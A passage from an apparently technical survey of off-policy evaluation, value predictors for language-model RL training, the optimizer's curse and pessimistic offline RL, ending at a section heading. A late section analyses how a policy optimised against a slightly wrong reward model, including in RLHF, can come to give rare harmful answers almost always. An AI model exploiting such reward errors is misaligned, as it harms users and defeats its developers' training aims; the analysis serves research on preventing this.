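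The D4RL tasks remained hard in later work. Van der Laan and colleagues fitted 60 FQE predictors in each of 220 cases, covering four robots, five datasets per robot and eleven target policies. They used held-out data to choose one predictor per case and divided its error by the range of true values among the eleven policies. The average result was about 0.6 when they chose with any version of the tournament and 0.73 when they chose by squared TD error. Someone who knew only the lowest and highest true values could guess the midpoint every time and never have an error above 0.5 on this scale.

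Increasing the validation data from 3,200 to 51,200 transitions barely changed these figures, so sampling noise in that data was not the main problem. Part of the error may come from the 60 candidates, since no selection method can do better than the best of them.

The error fell to about 0.09 when each logged episode followed one of the eleven policies chosen at random, so about one episode in eleven came from the target policy. Van der Laan and colleagues also trained the candidate predictors on these new logs, so the improvement reflects both better predictors and better selection among them. Including some episodes from the target policy helped far more than adding validation data like the original.

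### Simple checks of coverage

Before trusting any of these estimates, an analyst can count the records of each action that the target policy would take in each state. Only about ten of the 500 patients received fluids, which is little evidence for judging a policy that gives fluids to 80%. In continuous tasks, almost every exact count is zero or one, so the analyst has to group similar states and assume that they have similar values. The analyst knows which actions the target policy would take in recorded states, but cannot tell from the counts which unrecorded states those actions would lead to.

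Another check is the size of the weights. The ten fluids patients each have a weight of 40 and together account for 80% of the total, so the estimate depends mostly on them. Van der Laan and colleagues summarise the weights by their effective sample size and, in their experiments, discard estimated ratios if this is below 5% of the number of records. They also cap weights at 50. On the toy ward, the exact ratios have an effective sample size of about 3% of the number of records, so the 5% threshold would reject them. The threshold guards against noisy estimates but does not show whether the ratios are correct.

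A sample with no fluids patients can be detected from the average weight, but not from the effective sample size. Exact density ratios average 1 over the data distribution, but every weight in such a sample is 0.2/0.98, or about 0.2, so the records represent only about a fifth of the proposed policy's decisions. Many methods rescale the weights to average 1, which hides this gap, so the average should be checked before rescaling.

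### Which new data would help most?

If the hospital could collect more data, patients who receive fluids would be by far the most informative. With an accurate predictor, the standard error for the 500 patients is about 0.13. Adding 30 patients who receive fluids would halve it, but under the clinicians' usual policy that would take about 1,500 more admissions.

Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, derive the best data-collecting policy for a known target policy. They consider tasks with one decision and yes-or-no rewards, and estimate the policy's value by inverse-propensity weighting. In a single state with $N$ records, the variance of the estimate is

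$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_a \frac{\pi(a)^2\mu(a)}{b(a)} - V^2\Big],$$

where $V$ is the target policy's value. The policy that minimises it is

$$b^*(a) \propto \pi(a)\sqrt{\mu(a)}.$$

Actions that the target policy favours need more records. Actions that often succeed also need more, because a reward of zero adds nothing to the estimate, whatever its weight. Suppose one action succeeds 90% of the time and another succeeds 10% of the time, and the target policy chooses the first with probability 0.1. The best data-collecting policy would choose the first with probability 0.25.

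On the toy ward, the best policy for collecting data gives fluids to 75% of patients. With 500 patients, the resulting estimate has a standard error of about 0.022, compared with 0.18 from the clinicians' data. Running the proposed policy itself would also give 0.022. Almost all of the improvement comes from collecting enough records of the neglected treatment, and the exact proportions matter little. However, doctors may have avoided that treatment because they consider it dangerous, in which case a hospital could not ethically collect the data.

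The formula requires the success rates, which the analyst is usually still trying to learn. If the analyst uses the predictor's estimates instead, a mistake in them can reduce the data available to detect it. Suppose the target policy chooses equally between two actions that both succeed 90% of the time, but the predictor puts the second action's success rate at 1%. The formula then assigns the second action fewer than 10% of the records, and the variance is about 20 times what running the target policy would give. If the success rates are completely unknown, running the target policy gives the smallest worst-case error.

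Between these extremes, Douglas and colleagues move each estimated success rate towards the average across actions, and further when the estimates are noisier. This is the same calculation as the posterior mean for a single observation. In their simulations, this method often gave more accurate estimates than running the target policy, even when the derivation's assumption of normal distributions did not hold.

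In longer tasks, an action also affects the estimate through the states that follow it. *Behaviour Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a rule that accounts for how much the next state's value varies after each action. The rule chooses the current action as if the target policy would make all later decisions, which keeps the calculation manageable.

Researchers can search for a data-collecting policy in a simulator, but the real environment may behave differently. *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such differences on randomly generated decision problems and an inventory task. For each method, the researchers searched for the change in transition probabilities that most increased the variance of its estimates. Under these changes, variance rose by more for two earlier data-collection designs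 than for running the target policy itself.

Chen and colleagues alternate between changing the simulated transitions to make the estimate as noisy as possible and adjusting the data-collecting policy to reduce that noise. The resulting policy had the smallest increase in variance, and the lowest variance when all the methods faced the same altered environment. The tests were small, with 30 states and 15 actions in the random problems. The method protects only against the kinds of change that the user allows in the simulator.

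One dataset may also be needed to evaluate several target policies. For tasks with one decision, Douglas and colleagues show that the best design comes from replacing $\pi(a)$ in the formula with the root mean square of the policies' probabilities for that action. If the ward is equally interested in policies that give fluids to 80%, 40% and 0% of patients, it should give fluids to about 36% while collecting the data.

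## Can one predictor serve policies it was not trained on?

A hospital that wants to compare several treatment policies can fit a separate value predictor for each, but each predictor goes out of date when its policy changes. On the toy ward, a predictor fitted to the clinicians' policy would still return 0.892 for an arriving patient after the clinicians switched to giving fluids to 80% of patients, although the new policy's value is only 0.58. While a policy is being trained, every update causes this problem.

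The alternative is a predictor $f(s,\pi)$ that takes a description of the policy as a second input. The same parameters then give predictions for every policy that can be described this way, including policies that nobody has run.

### Generalising over policies as well as states

*What About Inputing Policy in Value Function* (2020) writes the error of such a predictor as an average over policies as well as states. If each policy's own visits supply the weights on the states, the average squared error is

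$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[(f(s,\pi)-V^\pi(s))^2\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of policies that the predictor has to serve. The training data contain a limited number of policies, so a policy can be rare or missing in the same way that a state can.

On the toy ward, a policy that gives fluids to a share $p$ of patients has a value of $0.9 - 0.4p$ on arrival. Suppose the hospital knows only the overall survival rates under two past policies, with $p = 0.02$ and $p = 0.1$, from 500 patients each. Each rate has a standard error of about 0.015. A straight line through the two rates gives the right value for $p = 0.8$ on average, but with a standard error of 0.19, because 0.8 is so far from 0.02 and 0.1. With individual records, the hospital could instead use the survival of the roughly 60 patients who received fluids, which gives a standard error of about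 0.05.

The straight line is also an assumption, and Arjovsky points out that generalising to a different distribution is impossible without assumptions about the task. The value could instead be $0.9 - 0.4p^2$, for example because only a second dose of fluids did harm. The line would then predict 0.86 for the new policy instead of the correct 0.64, however many patients the hospital had.

### Using the policy's parameters as its description

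An early approach was to feed the predictor all the numbers that define the policy. Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Parameter-Based Value Functions*, studied three versions, where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters:

| Predictor | What it estimates | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| $V(\theta)$ | Expected return from the start | Total reward of one episode |
| $V(s,\theta)$ | Expected return from state $s$ | $r + \gamma V(s',\theta)$ |
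| $Q(s,a,\theta)$ | Expected return after action $a$ in state $s$ | $r + \gamma Q(s',\pi_\theta(s'),\theta)$ |

Each training target uses the parameters $\theta$ of the policy that produced the record. Old records therefore remain valid examples of what their own policies achieve, and no density ratios are needed to correct them. Estimates for a new policy rely on generalisation across $\theta$. Faccio and colleagues added random noise to the parameters before each episode to make the training policies more varied.

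They tested $V(\theta)$ on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. After 100,000 steps of training, they froze the predictor, created five random policies, and repeatedly adjusted the policies' parameters to raise the predicted return, without running the policies. The resulting policies had an average return of 297, compared with 225 for the best policy used to train the predictor.

A second test used $V(s,\theta)$ and a fixed dataset of 100,000 steps in which the policy changed every 200 steps, so no policy had a complete episode. The best policy in the data had a return of 58. New policies reached 237 after 7,000 updates of the predictor, but their return fell to 167 as the predictor's training continued.

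These results show that the predictor could help find better policies, but they don't show how accurate its values were. Anyone who cannot run the new policies would also not know when to stop training, so they could miss a fall like the one from 237 to 167.

Both tests used policies that were linear apart from a final function that limits the size of the actions. In Swimmer, such a policy has 18 parameters, whereas one with two hidden layers of 64 units has 4,866. With larger policies, Faccio and colleagues obtained similar results only in the simplest tasks, and they say that their method works less well when policies have many parameters. One difficulty is that many different lists of parameters can produce the same policy. For example, swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the list but not the policy's actions.

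*General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2022) avoids this by describing a policy through its actions in a few "probing states", which are learned along with the predictor's other parameters. On the toy ward, "low pressure" would be enough as the only probing state, because the policies differ only there. In larger tasks, two policies that act the same way in every probing state get the same prediction, even if they act very differently in a rare state that is not one of the probing states.

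### V0: describing a language model by its record

*V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) predicts the probability that a large language model will answer a new prompt correctly. The model's billions of parameters are far too many to use as input, so V0 uses 256 of the model's successes and failures on other prompts instead.

The prediction is useful when developers train a language model on problems with checkable answers. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The training algorithm compares each reward with the model's expected success rate on that prompt, so that it reinforces answers that do better than usual. PPO gets the expected rate from a value predictor, which is often as large as the language model and needs constant retraining as the model improves. GRPO, a popular alternative, replaces the predictor with the average reward of several answers to the same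 prompt, which requires generating many more answers.

V0 uses a frozen language model to convert each prompt into 1,024 numbers, which a trained adapter turns into about 1,000 features. TabPFN, the prior-data fitted network for tables, then compares the new prompt with the 256 recorded prompts. When the policy changes, the developers replace the record without changing V0's parameters.

To build the training data, Zhang and colleagues ran GRPO on three models with 1.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. They saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after every 1,024 training samples, which gave about 247 checkpoints per model. Each checkpoint answered each of its prompts ten times, and they used the share of correct answers as the true value. These labels are noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.16 when the real success rate is 0.5.

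A predictor trained on such data can take a shortcut. Some checkpoints are much stronger than others, so it can reduce its loss by predicting each checkpoint's average success rate and ignoring the prompt. Zhang and colleagues counter this with an additional loss that compares two prompts for the same checkpoint, one solved and one failed:

$$-\log\sigma(u_{\text{solved}}-u_{\text{failed}}),$$

where $u$ is V0's score before conversion to a probability and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Raising both scores equally leaves this loss unchanged, so only differences between the prompts can reduce it.

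### How well did V0 work?

The first test followed the three models through training. The second used only prompts that were absent from V0's training data for every checkpoint. Both tests compared V0 with a conventional value predictor that was updated at every checkpoint. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a solved prompt receives a higher prediction than a failed one for the same checkpoint (0.5 is chance), and the mean squared error against the ten-answer labels.

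| Test | Model size | AUC, conventional | AUC, V0 | Squared error, conventional | Squared error, V0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing policy | 1.5B | 0.840 | 0.913 | 0.113 | 0.072 |
| Changing policy | 4B | 0.898 | 0.904 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| Changing policy | 7B | 0.830 | 0.879 | 0.140 | 0.099 |
| New prompts | 1.5B | 0.560 | 0.710 | 0.267 | 0.139 |
| New prompts | 4B | 0.512 | 0.689 | 0.474 | 0.138 |
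| New prompts | 7B | 0.527 | 0.693 | 0.583 | 0.165 |

In the first test, V0's main advantage came during the first pass through the prompts, when its AUC was 0.88 to 0.89 and the conventional predictor's was 0.64 to 0.73. For the 4B model, the two were almost equal over the whole run.

Both predictors did much worse on new prompts. The conventional predictor's squared error was above 0.25 for all three models, which is the most that always predicting 0.5 could give. V0 did better, but its typical error was still about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its AUC fell from about 0.9 to 0.7, which suggests that much of its success in the first test came from exposure to the same prompts with earlier checkpoints.

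V0 also predicted better with a longer record. In a separate experiment, its AUC rose from 0.54 with 32 past results to 0.59 with 128, 0.71 with 256 and 0.73 with 512. With only 32 results, it still correctly predicted which of two checkpoints would do better on the same prompt 77% of the time. A short record is therefore enough to estimate how strong a model is overall, but not to predict which problems it will solve.

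Both tests in the table used checkpoints from the same three training runs that supplied V0's training data. Zhang and colleagues also tested V0 on later checkpoints after training it on early ones, on stronger models after training it on weaker ones, and on competition problems and general science after training it on ordinary mathematics. They report that the AUC stayed high and stable. This is the most direct evidence that V0 works for unfamiliar policies, but AUC measures only how well the predictions are ordered, not whether the predicted success rates are right.

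Zhang and colleagues also used V0 to decide how many answers to generate for each prompt during GRPO training. A prompt that the model always solves or always fails gives GRPO no signal, so it is better to generate more answers for other prompts. The trained 4B model scored 50.2% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 44.6% when they allocated answers using success rates from the previous pass. That set has only 30 problems, so the gap amounts to fewer than two problems. V0's allocation also did better on three of the other four benchmarks and slightly worse on the fourth.

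### What V0 avoids by predicting only at the prompt

Developers choose the list of prompts, so the language models do not affect which prompts V0 has to evaluate. If the list stays the same, every policy starts from the same states, and the density ratio at the prompt is 1 for any pair of models. V0 still has to generalise to new models and new prompts.

When a language model is writing an answer, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and how often a state occurs depends on the model. Suppose a new model gives each token (a word or part of a word) in its usual answers 1.01 times the probability that the old model did. After 1,000 tokens, the density ratio is about 21,000. Visitation ratios stayed small in the earlier task with states in a circle because many routes led to the same state, but a partial answer contains its whole history, so only one sequence of tokens leads to it.

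The text written so far also doesn't determine the value, which depends on the model that continues it. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a 1.5B and a 4B model wrote essentially the same first half of a solution to a complex-number problem, reducing it to the shortest distance from a point to a circle. The 4B model then used the fact that the point was inside the circle to solve the problem with simple geometry, while the 1.5B model switched to trigonometry and made errors. If the weaker model's chance of success from the shared text is near 0 and the stronger model's is near 1, a predictor that receives only the text must be badly wrong about at least one of them.

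So a partial answer involves two policies, the one that wrote it and the one that will finish it. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) separates them by having a single model complete partial answers from several other models, which puts the values on a common scale. V0 avoids both problems, but it cannot be used to identify which step of an answer went wrong.

### Correcting V0 with a few new answers

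V0's successor checks each prediction against fresh data. *V0.5* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that V0 can be biased on unfamiliar or very complex prompts, and combines its prediction $V$ with the average reward $\bar v$ of $k$ new answers. Wrong answers count as −1 and correct ones as +1. The combined estimate is $w\bar v + (1-w)V$, with

$$w = \frac{\hat\Delta^2}{\hat\Delta^2 + 1/k}, \qquad \hat\Delta^2 = \max\big(0,\;(\bar v - V)^2 - 1/k\big).$$

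This resembles the posterior mean for a single observation, except that the weight given to the prior depends on the new answers. With four answers, the method keeps V0's prediction unless the observed success rate differs from it by more than 25 percentage points. If V0 predicts 75% and all four answers are wrong, the combined estimate is 8%, and the method samples more answers, up to about 16.

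Four answers are often too few to reveal a moderate error in V0's prediction. If the true success rate is 50% and V0 predicts 75%, the method detects no conflict 69% of the time. Even so, training with V0's prediction and four or eight answers per prompt gave better results than standard GRPO with 16. With one or two answers, training failed to converge because random variation often made the method discard accurate predictions.

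This correction requires running the target policy, which is cheap and harmless for a language model but not for a hospital.

### GenAC: reasoning before predicting

*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tackles the harder case of predicting midway through an answer. Its system, GenAC, trains a critic, a value predictor that learns alongside a policy. A conventional critic for a language model converts the network's internal signals directly into a number. GenAC's critic first writes about 300 tokens of reasoning about the problem and the partial answer, then gives the chance of success as a whole number from 0 to 10.

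The theoretical argument for critics that reason before predicting a value is that some value functions require a long sequence of calculations, while a transformer performs a fixed number of steps before producing its output. Writing out intermediate reasoning adds steps. The theory concerns specially constructed tasks and assumes unlimited reasoning length, so it makes the idea plausible but doesn't show that ordinary mathematics problems need such reasoning. In the experiments, increasing the size of conventional critics from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters did not make them more accurate, but larger reasoning critics were more accurate than smaller ones.

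GenAC's critic also receives the policy's size and recent average success rate. Removing this description and the instruction to infer the policy's abilities from the partial answer raised the squared error from 0.051 to 0.058. Training on the policy's own results made a much bigger difference. GPT-5, which received the same description but no such training, had an error of 0.129. The description cannot distinguish two models of equal size and average success that fail on different problems, but V0's longer record can in principle.

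### Does GenAC's critic learn transferable patterns?

Shan and colleagues trained both kinds of critic on problems from DeepScaleR, a mathematics dataset, and tested them on three other sets. They estimated the true value of each partial answer in DeepScaleR by having the policy finish it 16 times, and they built the other tests in a similar way.

| Test problems | Difference from training | Squared error, conventional | Squared error, GenAC | Reduction |
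|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | None | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 20.3% |
| MATH500 (easier) | Mild | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 39.3% |
| AIME 2024 (harder) | Moderate | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 52.5% |
| GPQA (science) | High | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 48.5% |

They conclude that GenAC's critic judges the quality of reasoning using transferable patterns, while the conventional critic relies more on memorising its training distribution. The percentages fit this explanation, but the errors fit it less well. Both critics were more accurate on AIME and GPQA than on their training problems, so prediction was not harder on problems that differed more from training.

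A likely reason is that those problems are difficult. If the policy fails nearly every problem in a set, a critic can have a low error by predicting values near zero, without evaluating any of the steps. GenAC's critic may have gained its advantage on AIME partly by detecting that competition problems are too hard for the policy. Detecting difficulty is useful and may transfer well, but it is different from evaluating reasoning. The largest absolute improvement, 0.052, was on MATH500, which differed only mildly. The AIME result also comes from just 30 problems, with 30 answers to each.

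*Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) suggests that a better test would compare next steps for the same partial answer, because a scorer that separates easy problems from hard ones may still be unable to choose between two such steps. In a similar experiment by Shan and colleagues, critics tried to choose the best of several candidate segments for the same problem. GenAC's critic found the best of eight 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the conventional critic and 12.5% by chance.

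Problem difficulty cannot explain that result, so GenAC's critic evaluates individual steps better, at least on familiar kinds of problem. Repeating the experiment with AIME and GPQA problems would show whether this improvement transfers.

*Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) examined two process reward models, which score the steps of an answer. It sorted answers by whether the reasoning and the final result were correct, and found that the models' scores followed the result much more closely than the reasoning. Correct results reached through faulty reasoning scored about as well as sound solutions. Such scores would be appropriate for a value predictor, which is meant to predict success. Accurate predictions of success are therefore weak evidence that a model evaluates reasoning.

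### Answers from a different language model

The four test sets in GenAC's experiment contained different problems, but apparently the same policy wrote and finished all the answers. The policy did change during full training, where it averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks in a single run with GenAC, compared with 50.9% over three runs with a conventional critic. Shan and colleagues attribute the growing gap during training partly to GenAC generalising better as the policy moved away from its starting point. However, both critics kept training on the new policy's answers, so the result does not show how well either would have worked for a policy it had not trained on. Each training step with GenAC also required about 2.1 times the computing resources.

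Tests of reward models provide some evidence about how predictors handle unfamiliar policies, although a reward model scores an answer, while a value predictor estimates how a particular policy will do from a given point. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that reward models become less accurate on answers from a different language model, by up to 7% for a type that learns its scores implicitly. It attributes such losses to differences in length, quality and structure. For example, Llama models tend to write fewer and more structured steps than Qwen models.

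This loss comes entirely from the unfamiliar text, because whether a finished answer is correct doesn't depend on which model wrote it. Partial answers from a new model can be unfamiliar to a value predictor in the same way, but the correct prediction may also change, because the chance of success depends on which model continues the answer. This is true even if the text looks entirely familiar, as in the complex-number problem.

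## What happens when the policy is chosen by using the predictor?

The methods described so far estimate the value of a policy that someone has already chosen. Engineers often use the predictor to choose the policy as well, by taking the actions with the highest predicted values. The predictor's errors then affect which states the policy visits. For example, if the predictor overrates fluids on the toy ward, the new policy gives more fluids and sends more patients to the state where the predictions are worst.

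### How selection causes overestimation

Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and each estimate of their value contains independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but anyone who picks the action with the highest estimate and reports that estimate as its value will be about 1.54 too high on average. With 100 actions, the average error is about 2.51. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler with naming this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

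The choice loses no value here, because the ten actions are equally good. Now suppose nine of them have 100 records each and the tenth has one. The estimates for the nine have a standard deviation of 0.1, while the estimate for the tenth still has a standard deviation of 1. The tenth action has the highest estimate 44% of the time, compared with about 6% for each of the others. When it does, its estimate is about 0.9 too high on average.

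If the rare action is really worth −0.5, it is still chosen 26% of the time. Unlimited records of the nine common actions would raise this to 31%, because their estimates would all settle at 0 and the rare action would be chosen whenever its single record was positive.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, trace the problem to a correlation between the chosen policy and the errors, since both depend on the same data. Let $\varepsilon(s,a)$ be the prediction minus the expected reward plus the discounted highest prediction for the next state. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy, $\hat\pi$ is the policy that follows the highest predictions, and $J$ is again scaled by $1-\gamma$, Jiang and Xie show that

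$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{d^{\hat\pi}}[\varepsilon] - \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi^*}}[\varepsilon].$$

Noise in the chosen policy's part of the formula does not average out, because that policy visits states where the errors are positive. The best policy does not depend on the data, so noise in its part tends to average out.

A guarantee for $\hat\pi$ therefore requires data that cover both policies. Nobody knows $\hat\pi$ in advance, so the usual guarantees require coverage of every policy that the predictor might produce. Jiang and Xie point out that such coverage can be impossible. In a task with two actions and 20 steps, where every sequence of actions leads to a different state, any dataset leaves some policy with a density ratio of at least a million.

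Bootstrapping makes the overestimation grow. To learn a policy and its values together, engineers often use the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} f(s',a'),$$

which contains the highest prediction for the next state instead of the prediction for a given policy's action. The maximum may fall on an action that the data never contain, where extrapolation alone determines the prediction. Consider a long chain of states with ten actions each, in which every action leads to the next state and every reward is 0. If each prediction adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1, each step adds 1.54 to the overestimate. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the predicted value of a state far from the end averages about 15.4. FQE for a fixed policy would have noisy predictions too, but they would average 0.

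### Can a second predictor correct the estimate?

One remedy is to choose the policy with half of the data and estimate its value with a predictor fitted to the other half. This works if the errors are pure noise, because the second predictor's noise is independent of which policy was chosen.

If the prior is correct, using the posterior mean also avoids overestimating the chosen action's value on average, without splitting the data. Suppose the true values of ten actions vary around 0 with a variance of 0.25, and each action has one record with a noise variance of 1. The highest record averages 1.72. The posterior mean shrinks it to a fifth of its size, giving an average of 0.34, which is also the average true value of that action. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, apply this idea at Meta, where randomised tests tend to overestimate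 the effects of the product changes that look best. They estimate the prior from data and adjust the amount of shrinkage for each experiment.

When the noise is equal, this correction lowers the winning estimate without changing which action wins. *Valuing Winners* finds that the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants accurate estimates or low regret.

Both remedies can fail when the errors are systematic. Suppose a common action is worth 1.5, a rare one is worth 1, and each half of the data has one record of the rare action. If the penalty in the fit pulls predictions for the rare action 80% of the way from the recorded value towards 2, both predictors value it at 1.8 on average. Choosing with the first predictor then selects the rare action about 93% of the time. When it does, the second predictor estimates an average gain of 0.3 over the common action, although the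 true result is a loss of 0.5.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, tested how large such false gains can be. They simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, based closely on a real programme, but designed the simulation so that no assignment could raise employment above the level achieved by random assignment. The standard method, which uses a predictive model both to choose assignments and to evaluate them, still produced estimated gains of around 60%. Gains reported in published studies of the real problem range from 22% to 75%.

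The false gains persisted under a more elaborate version of the method that resampled the data. Bastani and colleagues also constructed examples in which the false gain can be arbitrarily large even though the predictor is accurate on held-out data, the historical assignments are random, the function class contains the true function, and the analyst splits the data. They found 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven policies, and all but two relied on model-based evaluation.

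The simulation does not show that the published gains were false. After Bastani and colleagues shared their critique, one of the original research teams produced new estimates without a predictive model and found gains. Inverse-propensity weighting can produce such estimates. When the assignment probabilities are known, its estimates are right on average for any policy chosen using separate data.

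### Low error does not guarantee low regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) proves how far a bound on a reward model's error also bounds the regret of a policy chosen using that model. A reward model estimates only the immediate reward $R(s,a)$, which is the same for every policy, so unlike a value predictor it doesn't go out of date when the policy changes. The policy can still move to states and actions where the model is wrong.

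The theorems measure error on the data distribution $D$, as held-out error does:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\frac{|\hat R(s,a)-R(s,a)|}{\text{range } R}\right] \le \epsilon.$$

Regret here ranges from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. A data distribution is safe for a given error $\epsilon$ and regret limit $L$ if every reward model with error at most $\epsilon$ leads to a policy with regret below $L$.

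The encouraging result is that any distribution that includes every state and action is safe if $\epsilon$ is small enough. With $J$ scaled as before, it is sufficient that

$$\epsilon < \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\text{range } J}{\text{range } R}\cdot\min_{s,a} D(s,a)\cdot L.$$

The threshold is hard to meet because it depends on the minimum, the frequency of the rarest state-action pair. If that pair makes up a millionth of the data and $L$ is 0.1, the average error must be below about 0.00000007 of the reward range, even in the most favourable case. Fluri and colleagues show that the threshold is tight up to a factor of $\sqrt2$.

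For any fixed $\epsilon$, however, some distributions permit large regret. This happens whenever the states and actions of some bad policy make up less than $\epsilon$ of the data. Suppose 99.5% of a chatbot's recorded answers are helpful and worth 1, while the other 0.5% are harmful answers in an unusual style, worth 0. If a reward model scores the helpful answers correctly but gives the harmful ones 1.1, its average error is only 0.0055. The policy that maximises the modelled reward always gives the harmful answer, so its regret is 1.

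Collecting more harmful answers in that style would fix this case, but there may be many other styles. If there are at least $1/\epsilon$ bad policies with no states or actions in common, where $\epsilon$ is the error limit, no data distribution can give all of them enough weight, so every distribution is unsafe. With an error limit of 1%, 100 such policies are enough.

Fluri and colleagues also studied regularised policies, which are penalised for moving away from a reference policy. If the data include every state and action, and the reference policy is not the best choice under the penalty, a small enough error guarantees that the new policy has less regret than the reference. But for any fixed error and penalty strength, the new policy can have large regret if the data rarely include what a worst-case policy does.

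They prove a similar result for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers. RLHF usually penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy. The best policy under a penalty of strength $\lambda$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{\hat R(s,a)/\lambda}$. Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful answer one time in a million, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. If the reward model scores that answer 1.84 above the usual ones, the new policy gives it 99% of the time. The mistake adds only about 0.000003 to the average error. Capping the modelled rewards at the true maximum would prevent this particular failure, since the harmful answer could not score above a correctly rated good one.

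These worst-case results show that a harmful reward model with low error exists, but not that training is likely to produce one. Lukas Fluri acknowledges this in a summary of the paper and leaves open how often the worst case explains real failures of RLHF.

### Keeping the policy near the data

One response is to limit how far the new policy can move from the recorded actions. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, compare three common methods:

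- Weighted copying trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions and gives each one a weight of $e^{\alpha(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$, so actions with higher predicted values count for more.
- Constrained maximisation adjusts the policy to raise the predicted value of its actions, and adds a term that rewards it for giving high probability to the recorded ones.
- Sampling first trains a policy to copy the data, then draws $N$ actions from it and takes the one with the highest predicted value.

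The sampling method limits the action ratio to $N$, because an action that the behaviour policy takes with probability $b$ appears among $N$ draws with probability at most $Nb$. Suppose the predictor on the toy ward wrongly prefers fluids, which clinicians gave to 2% of patients. With ten draws, the policy gives fluids to 18% of patients, and its value is 0.83. With 100 draws, it gives fluids to 87%, and its value falls to 0.55. If fluids were the better treatment, the ten-draw policy would still withhold them from 82% of patients.

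The predictor can also be trained without evaluating unrecorded actions. Implicit Q-learning replaces the maximum in the bootstrapped target with an estimate $V(s)$ based only on recorded actions. It fits $V(s)$ with an asymmetric squared loss that gives weight $\tau$ to values above the estimate and $1-\tau$ to values below it. If half the recorded actions in a state are worth 0 and half are worth 1, the fitted value is $\tau$. A $\tau$ of 0.5 gives the average, and raising $\tau$ towards 1 moves $V(s)$ towards the value of the best recorded action. The method never needs a prediction for an unrecorded action, but it can still favour a rare recorded action whose estimate is too high.

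A policy that stays near the data can still control a system poorly. In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) trained policies for a simulated polymer reactor, some with implicit Q-learning and others by plain copying. Both kinds settled away from the desired operating point. The researchers added a separate learned cost model that corrects each action during operation.

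### Pessimism

A pessimistic analyst lowers the estimates more where data are thin, then chooses the action whose adjusted estimate is highest. In the example with nine common actions and one rare one, subtracting two standard deviations from each estimate would lower the common actions' estimates by 0.2 and the rare action's by 2. If the rare action is worth −0.5, it would then be chosen 0.7% of the time instead of 26%.

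The guarantee has a short proof, which Jiang and Xie give for a task with one decision. Let $L(a)$ be a lower limit on the true value $R(a)$ of every action, let $a^*$ be the best action, and let $\hat a$ be the action with the highest lower limit. Then

$$R(a^*) - R(\hat a) \;\le\; R(a^*) - L(\hat a) \;\le\; R(a^*) - L(a^*).$$

The loss is at most the uncertainty about the best action, no matter how poor the estimates for the other actions are. If the best action has few records, the same argument limits the loss relative to any action that has many.

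For longer tasks, Jin and colleagues propose pessimistic value iteration:

1. Start at the last step and estimate the reward of each action plus the value of the next state, which is zero after the last step.
2. Subtract a penalty $\Gamma(s,a)$ that exceeds the estimation error with high probability.
3. Limit the result to between zero and the largest reward that the remaining steps could give.
4. Choose the action with the highest result, use that result as the state's value, and move one step back.

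When the predictor stores a separate number for each state and action, the penalty is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n+1}$, where $n$ is the number of records for that pair. If the penalties are valid everywhere, the chosen policy's expected return is below the best policy's by at most

$$2\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big],$$

which is twice the total penalty along the best policy's path. The data must therefore cover the best policy, but not every policy that the algorithm might have chosen. Jin and colleagues derive valid penalties for tasks in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. Such tasks satisfy Bellman completeness, so the growth of errors in the earlier counterexamples does not arise.

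With neural networks, valid penalties are hard to calculate. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead changes the training loss. To the usual squared error it adds

$$\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim b}[Q(s,a)]\big),$$

where $\mu$ favours actions with high predictions and $b$ is the behaviour policy. Training then lowers the predictions for attractive actions and raises those for recorded ones. With a large enough $\alpha$ and slow policy updates, the predicted value of the policy is a lower limit on its true value.

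In tests on simulated robots, the method's gain was largest when the data mixed good and bad policies. On a Walker2d dataset with half-trained and expert behaviour, it scored 98.7, where 100 is roughly expert level. Soft actor-critic, the standard algorithm it builds on, scored 1.9. On data from a single policy, the method matched or slightly exceeded the best earlier methods.

### What pessimism gives up

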